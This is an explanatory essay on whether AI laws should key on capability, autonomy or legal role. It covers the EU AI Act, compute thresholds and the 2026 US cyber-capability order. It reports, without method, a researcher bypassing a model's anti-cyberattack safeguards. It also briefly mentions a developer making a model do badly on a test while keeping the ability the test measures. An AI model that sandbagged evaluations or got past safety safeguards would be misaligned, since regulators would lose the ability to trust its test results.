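# Should AI rules key on capability, autonomy, or the legal role a system occupies?

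## What a regulatory trigger is, and what capability, autonomy and legal role mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulations are statutes, executive orders and agency rules that place duties on the people and companies who build, sell or use AI systems. Each rule needs a test for what it covers, because the term AI includes software as different as spam filters, game-playing programs and systems that rank job applicants. Legislators have mostly based these tests on capability (what a system can do), autonomy (how far it acts without a human) or legal role (the job it does in a legal relationship, such as refusing a loan or buying goods for someone). Lawyers and officials disagree about which should matter most. The choice can determine whether a law covers a particular piece of software.

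Legal drafters have used all of these ideas before. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for legislators from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, traces the first definition of AI in the US Congress to the defence authorisation act of 2018. That definition mostly lists abilities, such as learning from experience, though its opening line also mentions working "without significant human oversight". The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill from the following year, instead covered "automated decision systems" based on how consequential the decisions involved were, regardless of the underlying technology. Drafters have since borrowed from both approaches, often within one text.

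### Triggers and duties

A regulatory trigger is the feature of a system, a use or a company that makes a legal duty apply. For example, the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties for high-risk AI systems. This category includes, among others, systems that their makers intend for certain sensitive uses. A company that puts such a system on the market must run a risk management process, record logs and provide for human oversight, according to the European Commission's published FAQ. Being in the high-risk category is the trigger, and keeping logs is one of the duties. A legislature could attach the same duties to a different trigger, such as running overnight without supervision, or keep the trigger and replace the logs with a licence or a ban. A critic may therefore accept what an AI law requires and still think it burdens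 the wrong companies.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) separates the regulatory target, which is what a rule governs, from the regulatory objective, which is the outcome the rule is for. For example, a rule can target a large AI model with the objective of preventing biological attacks. Much of the dispute over triggers is about whether a given target serves a given objective.

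AI laws usually contain several triggers in sequence. The EU Act's rules for systems apply only to software that meets its definition of an "AI system", but meeting the definition seldom creates any duty. The Commission's answers cite an estimate, made while officials were preparing the proposal, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. Further tests, such as the one for high-risk systems, identify the rest. Cavello and colleagues also observe that, across many laws, companion terms such as "deployer" or "consequential decision" often determine who has to comply, while the definition of AI itself has fairly little effect.

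### Why legislators use proxies

Article 3 of the EU AI Act (as amended in 2026 and reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Nobody can measure either for a new system before people have used it, so legislators choose a measurable feature as a proxy for risk.

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024), for example, contrasts a speed limit of 25 miles per hour, which is a rule, with a ban on driving "at excessively high speeds during inclement weather", which is a standard. A speed limit is meant to reduce the danger of collisions. That danger also depends on the weather, the traffic, the brakes and the driver's attention, but a police officer with a radar gun can measure only the speed. The rule is over-inclusive because it covers some harmless cases, such as driving at 30 along a dry, empty road at dawn. It is also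 under-inclusive because it misses some dangerous ones, such as driving at 20 over black ice past a school gate.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) defines both errors relative to the rule's objective. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating for that objective, and under-inclusive if it omits cases that do. So nobody can call a trigger too broad or too narrow without knowing its purpose. If the speed limit were meant to reduce noise, for example, it would be right to catch the driver at dawn. Schuett connects each error with a legal principle. Over-inclusion violates proportionality, which in the EU bars measures that go further than their aim requires, and under-inclusion makes a law less effective.

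A standard such as "excessively high speeds" avoids many of these errors, but drivers cannot be sure in advance which speeds are lawful, and a court may have to hear the circumstances of each case. Schuett also requires a legal definition to be precise and practicable, meaning that people can apply it clearly and with little effort, which is easier with numbers. Wang and colleagues attribute over- and under-inclusion more to the rule-like form of a test than to its technical content. Technical tests have both problems because drafters tend to write them as numbers. In their example, a threshold for computing power could cover a harmless climate model and miss a misinformation bot that needs little computing.

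Proxies also change behaviour. Wang and colleagues recount that EU legislation on genetically modified crops singled out one technique, recombinant DNA, and seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that induce random mutations. These methods fell outside the legislation and produced commercially attractive traits, with risks that may be as great or greater. An AI company can likewise redesign its product to fall outside a rule.

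### Models, systems and the parties who answer for them

Two pairs of terms determine where a trigger can attach, and the first is model and system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between the two ambiguous in many of them. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. By these definitions, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot and a database the chatbot searches belong to the system. A small set of extra parameters that someone trains and adds to the model belongs to the model.

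The EU Act similarly distinguishes models from systems. Recital 97 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*) treats models as components that become systems once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The Act has a separate category for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their products. It has no separate category for AI agents, which are systems that plan steps and use tools to pursue a goal. According to the Commission, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply.

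The boundary between a model and the application built on it can decide who is at fault. Sun and colleagues discuss the AlienChat case in China, where a court convicted an application's developers of producing obscene material. The court found them at fault, rather than the underlying model's developer, because components they had added to the system led the model to produce the material.

The second pair is provider and deployer. Under Article 3 of the EU Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds such a system for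 its own use is both provider and deployer.

The line between provider and deployer is not always clear. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the question of how much control a company must have over outsourced work before "having a system developed" makes it a provider. Wang and colleagues note that a deployer can also become a provider by substantially modifying a system or changing its intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose as the use for which the provider presents the system in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, so a provider has some influence over which duties it incurs.

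Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use these words differently in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They reserve "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model to a particular use, and call the business that puts it to work the "user". They add a "recipient", someone who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it, such as a loan applicant rejected by a bank's system.

### Capability

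Capability is what a system can do with good prompts and tools, regardless of what people use it for. It is a property of the model and its tools together. A model that can find and exploit flaws in banking software has that capability even if its customers only ask it for recipes.

The words "prompts and equips it well" matter because, as Wang and colleagues point out, one model can behave very differently after different prompting or further training, even on what seems to be the same task. A tester who makes little effort will therefore record less than the model can do. Regulators can estimate capability through tests or, more crudely, from the amount of computation used in training.

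Legislators can define a capability trigger in absolute terms, such as the ability to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, or relative to other models. The EU AI Act takes the relative approach. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

### Autonomy

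Autonomy is how far a system acts in a given deployment without a human directing or approving its steps. A model that sends letters itself has more autonomy than the same model drafting them for a clerk to read and post, though its capability is the same. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of recruitment software that suggests a candidate. The suggestion is a recommendation while people evaluate it, but it becomes a decision if the employer applies it automatically, even if the software stays the same.

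*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the robotics company Wybe Labs, bases a permit scheme on this point. Each permit would cover one robot doing one class of task at one site, so the same robot could work under light supervision in a warehouse and closer supervision in a care home.

Reed and colleagues call an AI fully autonomous when it can make decisions and put them into effect without human approval. They distinguish goal autonomy, the power to set the aim, from solution autonomy, the power to choose the means. In their account, the human user keeps goal autonomy, while agents have solution autonomy. They also warn that people who formally approve an AI's suggestions may at some point merely rubber-stamp them. The AI then has more autonomy in practice than the formal arrangement suggests.

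Two other legal uses of "autonomy" can cause confusion. The EU Act's definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but the Commission's guidelines require very little of it. Software that needs a person to type in data still qualifies if it then produces an output that nobody has specified exactly. In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that coordinates expert statements on English law, described AI as "a technology that is autonomous" in its draft on liability for AI harms. According to *UKJT consultation*, a summary by the law firm CMS, this meant that the link between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning opaque and the user's control limited. A chatbot could fit that description even if an employee checked every answer before it went out.

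### Legal role

A legal role is a function to which the law already attaches duties, such as deciding on someone's credit, being a party to a contract, or acting as a fiduciary (someone, such as a trustee, who is legally bound to put another's interests before their own). A system's role depends on its place in a relationship between people or companies, such as lender and applicant, buyer and seller, or adviser and client.

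Schuett compares two virtual assistants, one that reminds its user of friends' birthdays and one that can buy products. Only the second raises consumer protection questions. He classes the ability to make decisions with legal effect, meaning an effect on someone's legal status or rights, as a capability, but it fits better under role. A credit score calculated on a student's laptop changes nobody's rights until a lender uses it to refuse an applicant.

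An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot hold a role in the way that a trustee or a buyer does. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (7 July 2026), starts from the position that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies involved. To say that a system occupies a role is therefore shorthand for saying that it does work for which a person or company is responsible. For example, when lending software turns an applicant down, the lender has refused the loan.

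A role trigger can work without a definition of AI. Cavello and colleagues describe technology-neutral laws, which attach duties to conduct, outcomes or institutional roles without mentioning the tools used. Such a law on credit refusals would apply whether the lender used a paper scorecard or a neural network.

### Four systems against the three triggers

Four invented systems illustrate the differences. Systems B and D use the same frontier model, one of the most advanced general models of its day. The shopping agent pays without asking its user to confirm each purchase.

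| System | Capability | Autonomy | Legal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** A simple lending formula that refuses loans with no human review | Low | High: refusals take effect without approval | Decides on credit; the lender answers for it |
| **B.** A frontier model that only answers questions | High | Low: a person decides what to do with each answer | None |
| **C.** A shopping agent on a modest model that pays with its user's card | Modest | High: it chooses and buys by itself | Makes purchases for its user |
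| **D.** The model of B, given tools and left to run unattended | High | High | None fixed in advance; it depends on the task |

A capability trigger covers the question-answering model (B) and the unattended agent (D). Both use the same underlying model, and a tester who gave B the tools D has would find the same abilities in both. An autonomy trigger covers D, the lending formula (A) and the shopping agent (C), but not B. A role trigger covers A and C, and it covers D only if someone gives D work that carries legal duties.

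The wording of the autonomy trigger affects this result. The lending formula acts without approval but doesn't choose how to proceed, because a person fixed the calculation beforehand. A rule keyed on solution autonomy would therefore exclude A and cover only C and D. The three triggers would still cover three different sets of systems.

Other definitions in a statute can also change the outcome. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, place software that only executes rules written by humans outside the EU Act's definition of an AI system. If the lender's staff wrote A's formula by hand, the Act does not cover A, even though its refusals are as final as a trained model's. A consumer who sends C, the shopping agent, to buy a pair of shoes is using it for a personal, non-professional purpose and so is not a deployer. Any duties that the Act attaches to C would have to fall on someone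 else, chiefly the company that provides the agent.

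## The case for capability, measured by training compute

A frontier model that only answers questions, like system B above, has no legal role and takes no action by itself. Supporters of a capability trigger still want regulators to examine it, because a model that explains network security to one customer can help another break into a hospital's records. Many would identify such models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) set out the argument when the first rules of this kind were new. The argument has five main premises.

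### The premises

Some dangers exist before anyone has chosen a use for a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 addressed models that might help non-experts make biological weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. A thief who copies such a model can ignore its developer's intended purpose, and a duty that begins when a customer deploys the model comes too late to prevent the theft. Transformer's autumn 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls these risks "anticipated" because they come from abilities that models lacked at the time but might soon acquire. This argument leaves out many AI harms, such as bias in hiring, education and public services. Heim and Koessler would address that bias through rules on applications, and they think most AI requirements should not depend on compute at all.

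Capability tends to rise with compute. Researchers have fitted equations, called scaling laws, that relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss has usually come with better performance on practical tasks, though that relationship is less regular. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that defends thresholds, cites GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance jumped when training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. The jumps give regulators a reason to examine the largest models before release, but they also mean that nobody can tell from compute alone which abilities a model will have.

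Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Suppose each correlation were 0.8, the relationships were linear, and each quantity depended only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for roughly a quarter of the variation in risk. Much of the rest would come from factors outside the AI model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can withstand an attack.

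Large training runs can occupy tens of thousands of chips, so developers plan them in advance and can estimate the total compute before training starts. A regulator can therefore require developers to protect a model from theft while it is still in training. A rule based on capability tests could not apply as early, because the tests need a model to run on. The companies that rent out computing power can also confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code.

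Training compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer might make a model do badly on a test while keeping the ability the test measures, but cutting training compute while using the same algorithms generally produces a weaker model. By contrast, the seed producers who escaped the EU's rules on genetic modification switched techniques and still got the traits they wanted.

Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few start-ups or university groups can spend that much. This protection weakens over time, since the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. If that continues, more developers will come within the rule.

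### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count.

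Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The total of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 used in several American rules. To reach 10^26 with the same model, the developer would need to train it on about 42 trillion tokens. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, for which the research group Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

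Heim and Koessler also note that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Training the model in the example would take some 190,000 chip-weeks, or about twelve weeks on 16,000 chips, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

The formula covers the main training run, known as pre-training. Developers then improve the model with further training, and lawmakers have to decide whether to count it. Heim and Koessler would leave it out because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, the published scaling laws describe pre-training, and many other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Recital 111 of the EU Act, by contrast, also counts fine-tuning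 and the generation of synthetic training data.

### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act uses training compute to help identify general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged against the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

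A provider can contest the classification, but according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), it must argue that the model's capabilities don't warrant it, despite the compute. So the legal criterion in the EU Act is capability, and compute is evidence of it. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to notify the Commission but could still argue that its model is well behind the leaders.

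The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the factors it must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, the types of input and output, test results, the model's autonomy and its access to tools. Another factor is reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users there. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, says the Commission could also adjust the threshold or add others.

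The Commission's guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the change is significant. The suggested test, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025), is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the example, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that cannot find the original figure can use a third of the 10^25 threshold instead.

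Executive Order 14110 set its general threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure about the lower threshold, because specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models and depend more on the quality of their data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

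State laws have kept the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, and those above a revenue limit have further duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to do so.

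California, unlike the EU, uses training compute itself as the legal criterion. A mediocre model trained with more than 10^26 operations still counts as a frontier model, and the law does not cover the 400-billion-parameter model, which falls below that threshold, even if it turns out to be dangerous.

### How many models exceed each threshold

In July 2026, Prighter's copy of the Act's chapter on general-purpose models still listed the EU threshold as 10^25. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission gained the power to enforce that chapter on 2 August. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023, that experts and EU governments had asked for an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one.

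Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out 22 more. The newest models on its list date from mid-2025. Only two had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. They were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch labels speculative.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its slow scenario and 80 in its fast one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For the EU threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Both forecasts extrapolate from past trends in spending and model releases, and both have wide ranges. But even Epoch AI's slow scenario has ten models above 10^26, a threshold that no developer had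 officially reported crossing as of July 2024.

The counts also show that outsiders have trouble checking compute without help from the developer or its cloud provider. Where a developer published too little, Epoch estimated compute from test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the known figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold.

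### Whether compute still tracks capability

Better algorithms and data let developers train equally capable models with less compute over time, so a fixed compute threshold does not correspond to a fixed level of capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that, about every nine months, better algorithms contribute as much as doubling the compute budget. At that rate, the compute required for a given capability would fall about 2.5-fold a year.

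Suppose, in round numbers, that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| Years later | Compute needed for the same capability | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | At the line | Yes |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Only just |
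| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

The American threshold stops covering new models with this capability almost at once, and the EU threshold stops after slightly more than two years. At the slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, the EU threshold lasts about two and a half years. These estimates assume that the average rate stays constant, and nobody has shown that the compute needed for abilities such as designing a pathogen falls as fast as the compute needed for general language skills.

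More recent figures show much steeper falls in cost, but they measure a different thing, the price of a given level of AI performance. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that this price is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Epoch AI's September 2026 study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the fall at about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the yearly fall was 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold on another.

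These are all prices for running a trained model. They fall when chips improve or sellers cut their margins, neither of which changes the number of operations in training. They can even fall because a developer trains a smaller model for longer. A model with 100 billion parameters and 60 trillion training tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, as much as the earlier example, but needs only about a quarter of the computing for each token it produces. So a 13-fold fall in price does not mean that the EU threshold becomes outdated 13 times faster each year.

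Distillation is a more direct problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities with much less compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists distillation among the recent developments that make compute hard to account for. A regulator has to decide, for example, whether to count any of the large model's training compute toward the small model's total. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to settle this by covering models distilled from a frontier model, if their compute cost more than $5 million.

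Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several general tests. Training a model with 30 billion parameters, which can fit on a powerful consumer card when compressed, on 30 trillion tokens takes 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU threshold. General tests may not reflect the dangerous skills that regulators worry about most, but a lag of a year or less is short compared with the years it takes to amend the law.

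Developers can also use compute when a model answers. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before replying, and they do better on hard problems when they get more time. The same model, with the same training compute, can therefore be much more capable for a customer who pays for an hour of computation than for one who pays for a few seconds. Epoch AI declined to estimate o1's training compute from its scores for this reason. Transformer suggests that laws could count reinforcement learning, or even the compute used for answers. Counting reinforcement learning is fairly easy, and both the EU and California already count later training. Counting the compute used for answers is harder, because the amount depends on each customer and nobody knows it before release.

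### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept many of these criticisms but reply that compute should be used only to select the models that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler propose testing and assessing the risks of any model above the threshold, then using the results to decide which safeguards it needs. They compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out a fuller assessment of a contaminant only if its concentration is above a set level.

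Transformer's main objection to regulating models by their measured dangers, as critics propose, is the cost. This approach would require testing every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no such risk. Start-ups could not afford this, though large companies could. The other obvious first filters, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release.

The California report comes to a similar but more qualified conclusion. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, around the time he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated frontier models by their compute and training cost. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a threshold match the aim of the law. A law aimed at misuse, for example, would ideally use the results of tests for the relevant abilities. The report advises against using training compute alone and says it may work best, if used at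 all, as a cheap initial screen. The more than 60 responses to the draft were divided on whether compute thresholds are worth having, but all that discussed them acknowledged significant flaws.

If compute is only a filter, the duties it directly triggers should be light. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the proxy, the less costly and less final the requirements should be. The reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 fit that principle well. The EU Act goes further by also requiring providers to reduce systemic risks, though Heim and Koessler think its codes of practice could adjust those measures to test results. Illinois imposes a still heavier duty, annual audits, but only on large developers.

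The filter argument works much better against the charge of over-inclusion than against under-inclusion. Testing can show that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the regulator can then lift the extra duties. But nobody has to test a dangerous model below the threshold, so the mistake may come to light only after some harm.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. Transformer aims to catch a dangerous capability when it first appears, which has tended to be in the models trained with the most compute. A threshold near the frontier serves that aim, and it should rise as training runs grow. If runs keep growing fourfold a year, as they did in the period Heim and Koessler studied, a threshold set at the frontier in 2024 would be a sixteenth of the frontier by 2026. A government that wants to cover every model with a given capability, including later ones trained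 with less compute, would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, so one threshold cannot serve both aims for long. Lowering it would also cover more and more of the small developers it was supposed to exempt.

The EU Act has a partial remedy in Annex XIII. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a scientific panel can alert it to candidates. The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure without a new statute. California's law does not allow anyone to designate individual models, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. But the EU's remedy works only if officials find the right models and act on them. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities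 and moved work on the other systemic-risk criteria down the list.

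## The case for capability, measured by tests

The obvious way to catch dangerous models that a compute threshold misses is to test for the dangerous ability itself. A government that fears AI-assisted hacking can have testers give a model flawed software and record whether it finds the flaws and writes working attacks. The rule then applies only to models that succeed, regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

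A trigger based on tested capability doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient. It covers a small distilled model that has picked up a large one's hacking skills, and it exempts a huge model that is good only at translation. Legislators can also match the trigger to the harm they have in mind, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended for California. Because testing every model would be expensive, many supporters would keep training compute as a first filter.

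### Executive Order 14409

President Trump adopted a capability test for cyberattacks on 2 June 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order contains no compute figure. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a test and a procedure for using it.

Section 3(a) requires officials to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US signals intelligence, makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

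Under the voluntary procedure in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The public may get the model later than the partners do. Section 2 gives part of the reason for having partners. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, so that defenders can find their own weaknesses early.

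Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, and the economic official Ryan Baasch pushed for that clause, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Sacks also secured the 30-day limit and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. An earlier draft obtained by Gizmodo would have allowed up to 90 days.

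So crossing the threshold creates no legal duty, and a developer with a covered model may decline to take part. But section 3(c) restricts only section 3. The order leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the signing.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Officials had worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models since the company announced the first of them in April. By June its newest models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block help with cyberattacks. A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around those safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major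 Questions Remain*.

Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how serious the weakness was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. Sacks said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the demonstration had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

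On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The letter did not stop Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public rulemaking. It had often sent such letters to block chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identified two legal grounds in the letter: a power to control emerging technologies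 essential to national security, and a rule against diverting goods or technology to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Both grounds were doubtful, because Commerce had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of those partners and Anthropic. The requirement still applied to Fable 5. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request.

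Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

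### What set off the controls

Capability explains why officials were nervous about these models, but it doesn't explain the timing, because neither model became less able between 12 and 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that at least eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Commerce controlled none of them. This evidence comes from an interested party. If a weak model can repeat it, the demonstration was poor evidence of danger, but Fable 5 might still have done much worse things once someone had got past its safeguards.

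A safeguard failure fits the timing better. The controls followed the report of a bypass, and before they ended, Anthropic had worked with the government to train an improved classifier, a program that detects and blocks the behaviour in question. Mythos 5 is harder to explain this way, because the reported weakness was in Fable 5, yet the letter covered both models and Mythos 5 came back first.

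Access to it was restored for a list of approved organisations, which suggests that officials cared most about who was using it. The legal form of the controls also suggests this. The June letter based its restrictions on nationality, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick cited the government's evaluation of "diversion risks" when he withdrew it. But a rule meant to keep a model from Chinese and Russian intelligence services does not obviously need to exclude every Canadian.

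The most likely reading combines the three: strong hacking skills made the models candidates for control, the bypass prompted officials to act, and foreign access gave them something they could attach a legal duty to. A capability test alone would have given the same result on 12 June and 1 July, because safeguards and customer checks change the risk but not the underlying ability. Such a test therefore works well for deciding which developers need strong safeguards, but poorly for deciding whether a model should come off the market.

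Some observers suspected a less technical motive. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive. Nobody outside the government can confirm or rule out this explanation, because Commerce published no threshold for comparing Anthropic's models with other companies' models. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a clear and fair process.

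### A threshold that few people may see

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the finished version with selected companies and told them the government would not publish it.

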